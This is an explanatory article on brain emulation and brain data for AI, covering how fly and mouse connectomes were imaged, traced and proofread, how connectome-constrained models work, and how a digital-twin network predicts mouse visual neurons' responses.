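# Brain data as a route to AI: digital twins, connectome-based models and brain emulation

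## What brain emulation requires and why brain data returned to the discussion

Brain emulation is the attempt to reproduce in software a brain's parts, the connections between them, and how activity in one part causes activity in another. Nobody has done this for any animal, but since 2023 neuroscientists have built running models of large pieces of brain, some from recordings of living neurons and some from maps of the connections between them. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have started to ask whether the same data could make AI systems safer or more capable.

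### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell that combines incoming signals and passes a signal on. It receives input through its dendrites, a tree of fine branches, and sends output along its axon, a single long fibre. Incoming signals raise or lower the voltage across the cell's outer membrane. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse of about a millisecond that runs along the axon. Some sensory neurons in a fruit fly fire once or twice a second at rest, and others exceed 200 spikes a second when stimulated.

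An axon ends in synapses, junctions at which a spike releases chemicals (neurotransmitters) onto the next cell. An excitatory synapse pushes the receiving neuron's voltage towards its threshold, and an inhibitory synapse pushes it away. Synapses differ in strength, and their strength changes with use. Some changes fade within seconds, while others last for hours or days. Neuroscientists think learning and memory depend on the longer-lasting changes.

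The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, an adult fruit fly about 140,000, a mouse about 70 million and a human about 86 billion. A single mammalian neuron forms between 8,000 and 30,000 synapses, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a technical survey of the field. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, also count ion concentrations and receptor density as part of a brain's state. Hormones, neuromodulators (chemicals that alter how neurons respond) and glia (brain cells other than neurons) affect neural activity too. How much of this detail a working copy would need is an open empirical question.

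### How one might copy a brain

If a brain behaves as it does because of how its parts affect one another, a program that computes the same effects should behave in the same way. This is the argument that brain emulation is possible, and it suggests scanning the brain's structure, inferring how each part works, and then simulating all the parts together. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University, worked this out in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), which the field still uses as its reference document.

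Scanning at the necessary resolution destroys the tissue. Technicians fix a dead brain chemically, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each section, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from one image to the next, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and by how many synapses.

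A connectome does nothing until someone attaches equations to it. One of the simplest choices is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which treats the cell membrane as an electrical circuit with a leak:

τ · du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R · I(t)

Here u is the neuron's voltage, u_rest is the voltage it decays to without input, and I(t) is the incoming current. R is the membrane's resistance, and τ is a time constent that sets how fast the charge leaks away. When u reaches a threshold, the program registers a spike and resets u. Each spike from neuron j changes the current into every neuron i that j connects to, in proportion to a weight w_ij, which is positive for an excitatory connection and negative for an inhibitory one.

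The connectome shows which weights in the model differ from zero, and the synapse count gives a rough idea of their size. It does not supply τ, R, the threshold or the true strength of any synapse, because electron microscopy reveals little about the receptors and ion channels that determine them. Modellers have to assume these missing quantities and the rules by which synapses change, fit them to recordings of living neurons, or predict them from structural features. The last option shows some promise, as Zanichelli and colleagues point to work in mice in which the size of a synapse reliably predicted its strength.

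Modellers must also choose an equation for the neuron. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron needs as few as 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per simulated millisecond, but it has no dendrites and cannot fire in bursts. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which represents sodium and potassium channels explicitly, reproduces the shape of real spikes but can need more than a thousand operations over the same interval. Estimates for a human brain's 86 billion neurons vary with this choice, and some include still finer levels of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the roadmap's figures ran from 10^15 to 10^30 operations per second. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, passed 1.5 × 10^18 in 2024, which is more than enough for the low figure but short of the high one by a factor of several hundred billion.

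Sandberg and Bostrom proposed that an emulation's activity may deviate from the original brain's by less than the brain's own noise, meaning the variation an experimenter sees when repeating a trial on the same animal. Every model would fail a test that required identical activity, because two runs of the same living brain never match exactly and small errors in a simulation compound over time. Applying Sandberg and Bostrom's test requires recordings of living brains, which lag behind brain maps. No experiment has recorded more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once at single-cell resolution. The best efforts reach about 80 per cent of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons in *C. elegans*, and most rely on a signal too slow to resolve single spikes. The summary *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) names experimental data as the main barrier to better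 models, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

### Overtaken by language models

Some forecasters once expected brain emulation to reach human-level AI first. Its appeal was that engineers could copy a brain without having to understand intelligence. The economist Robin Hanson based his book *The Age of Em* (2016) on the premise that emulations would arrive before any other machine of human ability. Instead, language models, networks that learn to predict the next words of a text, advanced first, using text and computing power but no brain scans. Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (October 2025) describes them as ahead of humans on many cognitive tasks.

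Brain data returned to the discussion partly because there is now much more of it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that neural recordings now gather data about a hundred times faster than in 2008. Complete wiring diagrams, once available only for the worm C. elegans, now exist for adult fruit flies. AI contributed to this growth, since machine learning now does most of the tracing of neurons that human annotators used to do by hand.

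Concern about AI safety was another motive. Some hope that a system whose architecture mirrors the human brain would be easier to align, that is, to keep in line with human values. This hope drew Maximilian Schons, the physician who led the 2025 survey, to the subject, but in *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons (2026) is less certain of the idea because AI is moving so fast. Emulation would do little for safety if it arrived after the systems it was supposed to make safe, so *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* begins with the question of when emulation could come relative to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

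### Simulation, emulation and digital twin

People use "simulation" and "emulation" loosely, which causes a lot of confusion about what researchers have built. Zanichelli and colleagues take their distinction between the two from the 2008 roadmap. A *simulation* matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, but need not reproduce the internal processes behind them. An *emulation* matches the outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail.

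Their example is a language model trained on one person's diary. It may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, and to that extent it is a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary model fails as an emulation because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, so a great many different brains could have produced the same pages.

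Schons has been inconsistent about whether language models in general are brain simulations. He calls them successful brain simulations in his guide, but in his later essay he says they are not brain simulators, because their architecture differs from the brain's. The guide is closer to the formal definition, under which a simulation can have a different architecture from the system it simulates.

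The web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) sets minimum conditions for a model to count as a brain emulation, even a poor one. The model must cover approximately all the neurons, take its connections from an accurate synapse-level connectome, distinguish types of cell, use neuron models at least as detailed as integrate-and-fire units, and run at the timescale of spikes. A model that meets these conditions is a candidate, but it may still be inaccurate. The survey's two versions also define "whole brain" differently. The technical report requires 90 per cent of the neurons, while the web edition requires 95 per cent of neurons across 95 per cent of the volume. A fly model from 2024, with some 127,000 of roughly 140,000 neurons, meets the 90 per cent threshold but not the 95 per cent one.

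*Digital twin* comes from a different tradition and has no settled meaning. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes an embodied digital twin as a model built from the top down, using behaviour, recordings of neural activity and measurements of the body, whereas biophysical models are built from the bottom up, using anatomy. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* uses the term only for a model of one specific person's brain that researchers keep updating with new measurements. Mouse neuroscientists use it more modestly, for a network trained on recordings from particular animals to predict how their neurons respond. This last sense is the useful one for the models built since 2023. Such a twin can accurately predict the responses of a mouse's visual neurons and still fail the minimum test for an emulation, because nothing in it came from a connectome.

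### Three uses of data

To make a digital twin, a laboratory shows an animal films and records thousands of its neurons, typically with a microscope that detects the glow of a calcium-sensitive protein when a cell is active. An artificial neural network then learns to predict each neuron's response from the film and from the animal's behaviour, such as where its pupils point and how fast it runs. The trained network can predict how every recorded neuron would respond to a new film. This method doesn't measure synapses, so the network's weights are not estimates of real connections. Even the largest mouse recordings cover only about a million of the brain's 70 million neurons, all near the surface.

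A connectome-constrained model starts from dead tissue. It combines the tissue's wiring map with a judgement about which neurons excite others and which inhibit them, and an equation like the one above. The modeller switches on some of the simulated neurons, such as those that detect sugar, and the program computes spikes for all the others on the map, including many that no one has recorded in a living animal. Datasets that combine wiring and activity from the same individual are extremely rare, so modellers usually have to take the unmeasured physiology from other animals or assume it.

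Behavioural emulation uses records of what people write, say or choose, rather than brain data, to predict things like the sentence a person would probably write next or the answer they would probably give to a survey. Such records are cheap and nearly unlimited, which largely explains why language models got so far ahead. But they include no observations of neurons, so any claim about the process that produced the behaviour is an inference from the behaviour. The name is unfortunate, because behavioural emulation is a form of simulation by the 2008 definitions.

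This work raises the questions of whether these models bring brain emulation closer and whether brain data can improve AI without anyone emulating a brain. The answers could easily differ. A digital twin might yield something useful for machine vision without revealing anything new about a mouse's wiring. A good model of the fly brain might be progress towards emulation but of no interest to an AI engineer.

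Emulating a brain and using brain data to improve AI also require different evidence. For emulation, the evidence has to show that the model predicts accurately and that the biology in it is responsible for the accuracy. Experimenters can test this by replacing the measured wiring with shuffled wiring to see whether performance drops, or by silencing the same neuron in the animal and the model and comparing the effects. For AI, the test is whether a system trained with brain data outperforms an otherwise identical system trained without it.

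## How the fly and mouse wiring diagrams were made

Four projects produced the wiring maps that modellers now use most. FlyWire mapped the brain of an adult female fruit fly. BANC (Brain and Nerve Cord) and the male CNS (central nervous system) project each mapped a fly's brain together with its nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) mapped about a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex. The teams followed much the same procedure, and errors at one step carry over into the next.

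### Cutting and imaging the tissue

Technicians fix the tissue chemically, stain it with heavy metals so that cell membranes look dark under an electron microscope, and set it in resin. An ordinary light microscope is too coarse to show the smallest structures. A fly neuron's finest branches are under 200 nanometres wide and the gap at a synapse is 10 to 20 nanometres, according to *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026), the paper that describes BANC.

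For MICrONS, a machine cut the mouse tissue into 27,972 sections, each nominally 40 nanometres thick. According to *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025), people watched the machine in shifts around the clock for 12 days, ready to stop it if it was about to lose several sections in a row. Such a loss can make a thin axon impossible to follow across the gap, though losing a single section does little harm. Five microscopes then photographed the sections over about six months, producing two petabytes of images. In the reconstructed part, about 0.1 per cent of sections were missing, and none of the missing sections were adjacent. A change of knife, however, split the data into two blocks, and nearly all later correction went into the larger one.

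The male CNS team cut its fly's nervous system into 66 pieces, then repeatedly scanned the surface of each piece and shaved off a very thin layer, as Innovate UK's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* describes. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system*, report that the team shaved off the layers with an ion beam and ran seven microscopes for 13 months. Their images resolve 8 nanometres in every direction. BANC's images resolve 4 nanometres across each section but only 45 in depth, which makes a thin branch harder to follow from one section to the next.

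Software has to fit all these images back together. In MICrONS, it stitched about 95 million image tiles and then estimated, point by point, how far each section had shifted against its neighbours. This corrects the distortion around cracks and folds but cannot restore tissue hidden inside a fold. Bae and colleagues say displacement around large folds is the main cause of reconstruction errors. The male fly's 66 pieces left small gaps where they met. Michał Januszewski of Google Research told Ars Technica that a generative AI model redraws the tissue so that the seams disappear. The redrawn tissue is a guess, but it covers only a small gap.

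### Tracing neurons and correcting the result

To trace neurons, software has to decide which cell each point in the volume belongs to. The male CNS project used flood-filling networks, which start from a single pixel and find all the others in the same object (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*). The MICrONS software instead estimated whether neighbouring points belonged to the same cell, then joined the pieces.

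Both methods make two kinds of mistake. A false split cuts a branch off from its neuron, and a false merge joins two cells together. Many merges are easy to find because a neuron has only one nucleus. The first MICrONS tracing contained 7,050 merged objects that together held 17,753 neurons, and people and error-detecting software have since separated nearly all of them. Splits are harder to find because a small detached branch looks like any other fragment. One way to estimate how many splits remain is to count the synapses on fragments that haven't been matched to a neuron.

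People correct these mistakes by hand, which takes most of the labour. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) estimates that proofreading FlyWire took about 33 person-years. Fly laboratories first corrected the neurons they were interested in. Teams at Princeton and Cambridge then did most of the rest, with help from volunteers.

To check the result, the FlyWire team proofread 826 finished neurons again. The old and new versions agreed at 99.2 per cent on a score that combines missing and wrongly added pieces, weighted by volume. This suggests that the trunk and main branches of a neuron are accurate, but it is less informative about the thin twigs, which take up little volume but receive most of the input. About 94 per cent of the sending sides of FlyWire's synapses are on a proofread neuron, compared with only 45 per cent of the receiving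 sides.

### Finding synapses, transmitters and cell types

A separate network detects synapses. The one used on the FlyWire images predicts whether a point is on the receiving side of a synapse and, if so, calculates a vector pointing to the sending side, according to *The exponential distance rule-based network model predicts topology and reveals functionally relevant properties of the Drosophila projectome*. In flies, one sending site usually faces several receiving cells, and FlyWire counts each pairing as one synapse.

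Researchers test a synapse detector against synapses marked by hand. Precision is the share of detections that are real, and recall is the share of real synapses that the detector finds. BANC's detector reached 87 per cent precision and 78 per cent recall, the male CNS's reached 82 and 81, and MICrONS's reached 96 and 89. Analysts reduce the effect of false detections by ignoring weak connections. Dorkenwald and colleagues count two neurons as connected only if they share at least five synapses, although a companion study found that a threshold of two worked for the optic lobes, the fly's visual areas.

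This helps most if errors are independent. A detector with 78 per cent recall would then miss every synapse in a real five-synapse connection only about once in 2,000 cases, though it could easily miss one and leave the connection below the threshold. Tracing errors are not independent, because losing a twig means losing all the synapses on it.

Another network uses the appearance of a neuron's synapses to predict which neurotransmitter the neuron releases. In FlyWire, the options are acetylcholine, GABA, glutamate, dopamine, serotonin and octopamine. The team pools the predictions for all of a neuron's outgoing synapses to assign it one transmitter, then assumes that acetylcholine excites and that GABA and glutamate inhibit. Checks suggest that the predictions are accurate overall, but some fly neurons release more than one transmitter, which a single label cannot represent.

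The last step is to sort neurons into types by their shape and connections. FlyWire's annotators distinguished more than 8,400 types. Types matter to modellers because they connect a neuron in the map to recordings and experiments on the same type in other flies. Comparing maps reveals mistakes. Researchers revised over 44 per cent of the types in the hemibrain, an earlier map of about half a fly's brain, after matching it to FlyWire. Berg and colleagues had to revise only about 4 per cent of FlyWire's neurons when they added the male. Some of this work is becoming automatic. *Uncovering Sex Differences in the Drosophila Ventral Nerve Cord Through Connectome Alignment* (Matsliah, Salmon and colleagues, 2026) assigned types to about 13,000 neurons in a female nerve cord by aligning its network with two male ones, without using the neurons' shapes.

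### From a map to a matrix

For a modeller, the product of all this work is a table of numbers. Take three neurons. A releases acetylcholine and makes 12 synapses onto B and 30 onto C. B releases GABA and makes 6 onto A and 8 onto C. C releases acetylcholine and makes 3 onto A. With a threshold of five, the table looks like this:

| | from A | from B | from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| to A | 0 | −6 | 0 |
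| to B | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| to C | 30 | −8 | 0 |

Each row lists one neuron's inputs, and each column lists one neuron's outputs. The three synapses from C to A are left out because they fall below the threshold. All the numbers in a column have the same sign because each neuron is assigned a single transmitter. An error in the transmitter prediction is therefore more harmful than a few missed synapses. If the software mistook B for an acetylcholine neuron, both of B's entries would become positive, and A and B would excite each other, when in fact A excites B and B inhibits A.

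The simplest way to obtain the weights w_ij of the integrate-and-fire model is to multiply every entry by the same constant, but the images don't provide that constant.

FlyWire's full table has about 19 billion entries, but only about 2.7 million are non-zero at the five-synapse threshold. A typical neuron inside the brain receives input from 11 others and sends output to 13. Some have far more partners, such as CT1, an inhibitory neuron in the visual system with more than 5,000 input partners and more than 6,000 output partners.

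### Three maps of the fly

FlyWire contains 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them. The synapse detector found around 130 million in the whole brain, but more than half are missing from the wiring diagram because software or proofreaders could not assign both ends to a neuron. BANC and the male CNS have the same problem. Berg and colleagues recommend reporting the share of synapses with both ends on proofread neurons, because a high share for one end can hide a low share for the other.

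| | FlyWire | BANC | Male CNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and region | Female, brain | Female, brain and nerve cord | Male, brain and nerve cord |
| Published | October 2024 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
| Neurons | 139,255 | about 156,000 | about 166,700 |
| Proofreading | 33 person-years | 38.6 person-years | 44 person-years |
| Synapses with both ends identified | about 42% | 18% | 40% |

The final paper on the male CNS, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 3 September. MRC LMB, the British laboratory that co-led the project, reports 11,710 cell types in *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. Published synapse counts for this map range from 124 million to over 300 million. The higher number is probably the total that the software detected (312 million in the 2025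 version of the paper), and the lower number is probably the 40 per cent with both ends identified.

How much the missing synapses matter depends on which ones are missing. If every connection lost the same proportion, the relative strengths in the matrix would stay the same, and a modeller could correct for the loss by changing one constant. FlyWire's losses vary between brain regions, so this is only roughly true. Comparisons between animals are more encouraging. Bates and colleagues found that BANC's normalised synapse counts agreed well with those of other maps for matching cell types, even though BANC has the lowest share of fully identified synapses. FlyWire's strong connections also largely agree with the hemibrain's. One exception is the mushroom body, which flies need for learning about smells and whose main neurons vary a good deal between individuals.

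BANC and the male CNS both include the nerve cord, which matters for simulating movement because it contains the motor neurons for the legs and wings. FlyWire includes only 106 motor neurons, all for the head. The brain controls the rest of the body through about 1,300 descending neurons that run down the neck, and experimenters have linked some of these to particular actions. *Comparative connectomics of Drosophila descending and ascending neurons* lists a neuron called DNa02 for turning, a group called moonwalker neurons for walking backwards, and the giant fibres for escape. A simulation of the brain alone can predict that DNa02 fires, but the modeller has to add the rule that this makes the fly turn.

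*Organization of circuits linking descending input to motor output*, a study of a male fly's nerve cord, reports that descending neurons rarely contact motor neurons directly. A simulation that wired descending neurons straight to muscles would leave out the circuits in between, which coordinate the limbs. Bates and colleagues also estimated how strongly each neuron in BANC influences every other. They concluded that motor neurons respond mainly to sensory neurons in the same part of the body, so that a leg's movements depend heavily on signals from that leg. Their estimate comes from a simplified linear model of how signals spread, not from recordings. If it is right, a brain-only simulation lacks the circuits that most directly control movement.

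Separate maps of the brain and the nerve cord already existed, but they came from different flies, and researchers had matched only a minority of the neurons that run between the two. With a joined map, researchers can follow a pathway from the eye to the leg in one animal. But BANC lacks the lamina, the first stage of visual processing after the eye, and researchers could not reconstruct some of the male's photoreceptors, so simulations of vision may still need FlyWire's data.

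### Recording a mouse before mapping it

All three fly maps came from animals whose neurons nobody had recorded. MICrONS recorded the mouse first and mapped the same tissue afterwards.

The recordings used calcium imaging. When a neuron fires, calcium flows into it. The MICrONS mouse carried a gene for GCaMP6s, a protein that glows more brightly when it binds calcium, and a laser microscope measured the glow of thousands of cells deep in the living cortex. Software then outlined each cell body and converted its brightness into an estimate of activity. Calcium stays in the cell much longer than a spike lasts, so the signals from spikes that come close together blur. Only excitatory neurons made the protein in this mouse, so the recordings leave out inhibitory neurons.

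Experimenters at Baylor College of Medicine recorded the mouse's neural activity in 14 sessions over about a week. The mouse stood on a treadmill with its head held still and watched about 84 minutes of video per session, mostly ten-second clips from films, sports footage and computer-generated scenes. Cameras and sensors tracked its pupil and running speed. The team showed six of the clips ten times in every session to see how reliably each neuron responded. After removing duplicates between sessions, it estimated that it had recorded 75,909 different neurons. Wang, Fahey and colleagues explain in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025) that the team chose natural films partly to train a model of the mouse's responses, so that it could keep experimenting on the model after destroying the tissue.

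The Allen Institute then cut and imaged the tissue, and a team at Princeton University traced the cells. To find each recorded neuron in the electron microscope images, researchers marked 2,934 cell bodies and blood vessels as landmarks in both sets of images and calculated how to bend one set to fit the other. Landmarks ended up an average of 3.8 micrometres from their correct positions. That is less than the width of a typical cell body, but in crowded tissue it can still leave doubt about which of several neighbouring cells is the right match. Experts therefore matched 15,439 neurons by hand. Two automatic methods matched many more and agreed with the experts 83 or 84 per cent of the time. When the team kept only the matches on which both methods agreed, 29,620 neurons remained and agreement with the experts rose to 89 per cent. As a further check, the researchers compared recordings from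 different sessions that they had independently matched to the same neuron. These resembled each other more than they resembled recordings from adjacent neurons.

Far fewer of the recorded neurons have reliable wiring. The software detected 524 million synapses in the MICrONS volume and traced dendrites well enough to assign 99 per cent of incoming synapses to the right cell, but it traced axons much less accurately. By September 2024 proofreaders had corrected the axons of 1,433 neurons, to varying degrees of completeness, so at most that many neurons can have both a recording and a corrected axon. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* compared wiring with activity and found that neurons with similar responses tend to connect. For that study, proofreaders traced the full axons and dendrites of only 85 excitatory neurons.

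Bae and colleagues use one corrected neuron to show what data are available. The neuron makes 1,412 synapses, of which 1,053 land on cells with an identified nucleus and 359 on loose fragments. Only 365 land on neurons that also have a matched recording. The block's edges also cut off many axons, so even perfect proofreading would leave the inputs from the rest of the brain unknown.

A full-time proofreader extending axons makes 400 to 600 corrections a week, and a long axon can need 100 to 1,000, so one axon takes between about a day and two and a half weeks. Januszewski and Jain therefore regard better automatic tracing as the way to map larger brains at a reasonable cost. Their group and its collaborators have also released a preliminary dataset, Fish Fire&Wire, that combines activity and structure for the whole brain of a single larval zebrafish. Because it covers the whole brain, it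 would not leave out inputs from other parts of the brain.

### What the images leave out

Perfect tracing would still leave a modeller without much of what a simulation needs. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, a review of the field, list many of the omissions. The most important for a simulation are:

- The strength of each synapse, to which the synapse count is only a rough guide.
- Gap junctions, the channels through which current flows straight from one neuron to another. FlyWire's images are not sharp enough to identify them, so the map contains chemical synapses only.
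- The effects of neuromodulators. Software can predict which neurons release dopamine or serotonin, but the images do not show how far the chemical spreads, which cells respond, or how much was present at a given moment.
- Excitability, meaning how easily a neuron fires. Some large fly neurons also have compartments that work semi-independently, so treating each as a single unit may be wrong.
- The rules by which synapses change. The images capture one moment in one animal's life, with no record of how experience altered the wiring or would have altered it next.

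Glia do appear in the images, but FlyWire's proofreaders have corrected only a few of them.

Researchers who use the synapse matrix as a set of weights usually assume that every synapse is equally strong, that every neuron has the same threshold and that nothing changes with use. None of these assumptions is true of a real fly, but a model built on them may still predict well if the wiring matters more than the differences it leaves out.

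Expansion microscopy could supply some of the missing information. Researchers fill the tissue with a gel, anchor its proteins to the gel and add water, which makes the sample swell. LICONN (light-microscopy-based connectomics), which Johann Danzl's group at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria developed with Google Research, enlarges brain tissue about sixteenfold in each direction. A standard light microscope can then resolve details of roughly 20 nanometres, enough to trace neurons and find their synapses.

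The main advantage of light-based imaging over electron microscopy is that researchers can tag chosen proteins with fluorescent labels in the same tissue they trace. The wiring map could then, in principle, include the proteins that form receptors or gap junctions. A related technique, neuron barcoding, makes neurons produce different combinations of marker proteins, so that software can recognise two separated fragments as parts of one cell. That would help with the splits that take proofreaders so long to repair. Kyllmann and Keesey list both techniques among the advances making whole-brain maps more practical. However, the LICONN demonstrations covered blocks of mouse tissue much smaller than the MICrONS volume. A protein label also shows only that a receptor is present, so researchers still have to record from living neurons to find out how strongly a synapse acts or how it changes with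 experience.

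## The digital twin of mouse visual cortex

Modellers who want to predict how neurons respond have to learn this from recordings, because electron microscope images do not show what makes a neuron respond. Wang and colleagues recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 awake mice watching a screen, and trained a network to predict the neurons' responses. They then used the network to build a digital twin of the MICrONS mouse.

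### One frame through the network

The network has four modules. The image on the mouse's retina differs from the video frame on the monitor because the mouse moves its eyes and each mouse sits at a slightly different angle to the screen. The *perspective module* corrects for this. It converts the pupil's position, filmed by a camera, into three angles of rotation for the eyeball. It then traces a ray from each point on a model retina to the monitor and gives that point the brightness of the pixels where the ray lands.

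The *modulation module* represents the animal's state, because running and arousal change how visual neurons respond. At each step it takes the mouse's running speed, its pupil diameter and the rate at which that diameter is changing. It combines these with its own previous state to produce eight numbers.

Most of the computation happens in the *core*. Its first half consists of 3D convolutions, small filters that slide across the picture and across successive frames. Because each filter spans several frames, it can respond specifically to an edge moving left, which a filter applied to a single frame could not do. The filters use only present and past frames. The second half of the core is a recurrent network, whose output depends partly on its own state one step earlier. This network also takes in the eight numbers from the modulation module. The core outputs 512 maps, each giving the strength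 of one learned feature at every place in the visual field.

All the neurons in a recording share these three modules, and only the *readout* differs between them. For each neuron it holds a position in the visual field and 512 weights, one per map. The readout takes the values of the maps at the neuron's position, written as the list **h**, multiplies them by the weights **w**, adds up the products and a constant b, and applies an exponential:

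r = exp(**h** · **w** + b)

The result, r, is the neuron's predicted activity for that frame, and the exponential ensures that it is never negative. The model predicts activity for every frame, about 30 times a second. The microscope measured each neuron only six or seven times a second, so Wang and colleagues interpolated between measurements.

### Training one core on eight mice

Training adjusts the modules to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the recordings. Wang and colleagues used a loss based on the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of random events and has a variance equal to its mean. If y is the recorded response and r the predicted one, the loss is the sum over all neurons and moments of

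r − y log r

For any y, the loss is smallest when r equals y. It penalises a given error less when the response is large. Predicting 3 for a recorded response of 2 puts the loss 0.19 above its minimum, while predicting 21 for a recorded response of 20 puts it only 0.02 above. This suits neurons because their strong responses usually vary more between trials than their weak ones.

The recorded values are estimates from calcium signals, not true counts, so the Poisson formula is only an approximation. The Poisson loss still improved accuracy more than any of the modules' refinements, with a difference of 9.6 per cent between it and squared error. Removing the perspective module reduced accuracy by 2.3 per cent, removing the modulation module by 2.8 per cent, and using filters without a time dimension by 0.88 per cent.

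The amount of data mattered even more, and one mouse can provide only about an hour of data per session before its attention or the quality of the recording declines. Wang and colleagues therefore pooled more than 900 minutes of responses to natural video from eight mice, covering about 66,000 neurons in six visual areas, and trained a single core on all of it. They then froze the core's weights and fitted only the perspective module, the modulation module and the readout for each new mouse.

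This works only if the visual cortices of different mice compute similar features and individual neurons differ mainly in which features they use. As a control, Wang and colleagues trained "individual models", which had the same four modules but learned all of them, including the core, from the new mouse's data alone.

### How to score a prediction

To allow for the variation between repeated trials, Wang and colleagues showed their test clips several times and averaged each neuron's responses. They then calculated the normalized correlation:

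CC_norm = CC_abs / CC_max

CC_abs is the ordinary correlation between the averaged response, ȳ, and the averaged prediction. CC_max is the highest correlation that a perfect model could be expected to reach, given the noise that remains after averaging:

CC_max = √[ (N · Var(ȳ) − mean Var(y)) / ((N − 1) · Var(ȳ)) ]

N is the number of showings. Var(ȳ) measures how much the response averaged over showings varies during the clips. Mean Var(y) is the same quantity calculated for each showing separately and then averaged.

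In an example with invented numbers, a mouse watches a clip 10 times. One neuron's averaged response has a variance of 1.00, and its responses to single showings have an average variance of 4.24. Then (10 × 1.00 − 4.24) / (9 × 1.00) = 0.64, and the square root gives a CC_max of 0.80. If the model's predictions correlate with the averaged response at 0.56, CC_norm is 0.56 / 0.80 = 0.70.

The 0.64 in this example estimates the variance that recurs every time the clip plays. Squaring 0.70 gives 0.49, so the model captures about half of this repeatable variance. But the repeatable part makes up only 15 per cent of the variance in a single showing (0.64 out of 4.24). A model with a high CC_norm therefore predicts a neuron's average response well but may predict very little of its response to a single showing.

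### Accuracy on new mice and new stimuli

The architecture improved on earlier work even without pooled data. Wang and colleagues trained it on the same recordings from three mice as the previous best model of responses to video, and its CC_norm was 25 to 46 per cent higher. In newly recorded mice, it predicted responses in the higher visual areas about as well as in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes, although neurons in the higher areas respond to more complex features.

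The shared core helped most when there was little data from a new mouse. In tests on four mice, models with the frozen core exceeded a median CC_norm of 0.65 with less than 30 minutes of video from the new animal, whereas individual models needed more than 60 minutes. Each session with the MICrONS mouse yielded only about 42 minutes of usable training data. Individual models of those sessions reached medians across neurons of 0.48 to 0.65, and models with the frozen core reached 0.58 to 0.76.

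Wang and colleagues also tested the models on stimuli unlike their training data: still photographs, drifting striped patches, flashing dots, moving noise patterns and fields of moving dots. This test is harder because a network trained only on natural video can rely on regularities that artificial patterns lack. The frozen core improved predictions for every type of stimulus. For the striped patches, models with the frozen core reached a median above 0.55 with 16 minutes of natural video from the new mouse, while individual models needed over an hour.

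Many neurons in the visual cortex respond best to edges at a particular angle. To test whether the model reproduced these preferences, Wang and colleagues showed moving noise patterns to three mice and to their models, with about 30,000 neurons in all. For the 11 per cent of neurons with the strongest orientation tuning in the model, the preferred angles in animal and model differed by a median of 4 degrees. For a broader group of 43 per cent, the median difference was 7 degrees. Random guessing would give a median difference of 45 degrees. The remaining neurons had weaker tuning, and a single preferred angle describes many of them poorly.

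### Functional barcodes

The 512 readout weights compactly describe what a neuron responds to. Wang and colleagues call them a *functional barcode*. Some neurons in the MICrONS mouse were recorded in more than one session, and barcodes from the same neuron resembled each other more than they resembled those of nearby neurons. The barcode therefore describes something fairly stable about the neuron.

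The barcodes also carry some information about anatomy, although the model had no anatomical data in training. A simple classifier used them to assign neurons to one of four visual areas with 68 per cent accuracy (chance is 25 per cent). Another classifier sorted neurons into 11 types of excitatory cell, which anatomists had defined by shape, with 32 per cent accuracy (chance is 9 per cent). Both figures are averages of the accuracy for each category, so common categories don't count for more than rare ones.

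Imaging depth may confound the result for cell types. Different types lie at different depths in the cortex, and the microscope's signal gets noisier with depth. A classifier could therefore infer the depth from the noise and guess the type from that, without using anything about the neuron's function. To test this, Wang and colleagues compared a classifier given only the imaging depth with one given both the depth and the barcode. Adding the barcode improved the fit by far more than chance would explain. This shows that the barcode contains some information about type beyond depth, but not how much that information contributed to the classifier's accuracy, which was only 32 per cent.

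### Which neurons connect

Similar neurons may tend to connect because their branches run close together, or because synapses form selectively between neurons already within reach. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* used the MICrONS map to distinguish between these explanations. The study started from 148 neurons with proofread axons and identified 4,811 neurons that received synapses from them and had also been recorded.

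The team compared each sending neuron's partners with two control groups. The first was near misses, neurons whose dendrites came within 5 micrometres of the axon but received no synapse from it. The second was neurons in the same region whose dendrites never came that close. If proximity alone determined the wiring, the partners would be no more similar to the sending neuron than the near misses.

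The team used the digital twin to measure how similarly pairs of neurons respond. The MICrONS mouse had watched only six clips repeatedly, too few for a good estimate, so the team used the twin to predict responses to 250 new clips and correlated those predictions. To check this method, the researchers recorded other mice watching 30 clips ten times each. The twin's correlations were closer to those from the 30 clips than correlations calculated from real responses to six clips were. A model can outperform direct measurement because its predictions contain no trial-to-trial noise.

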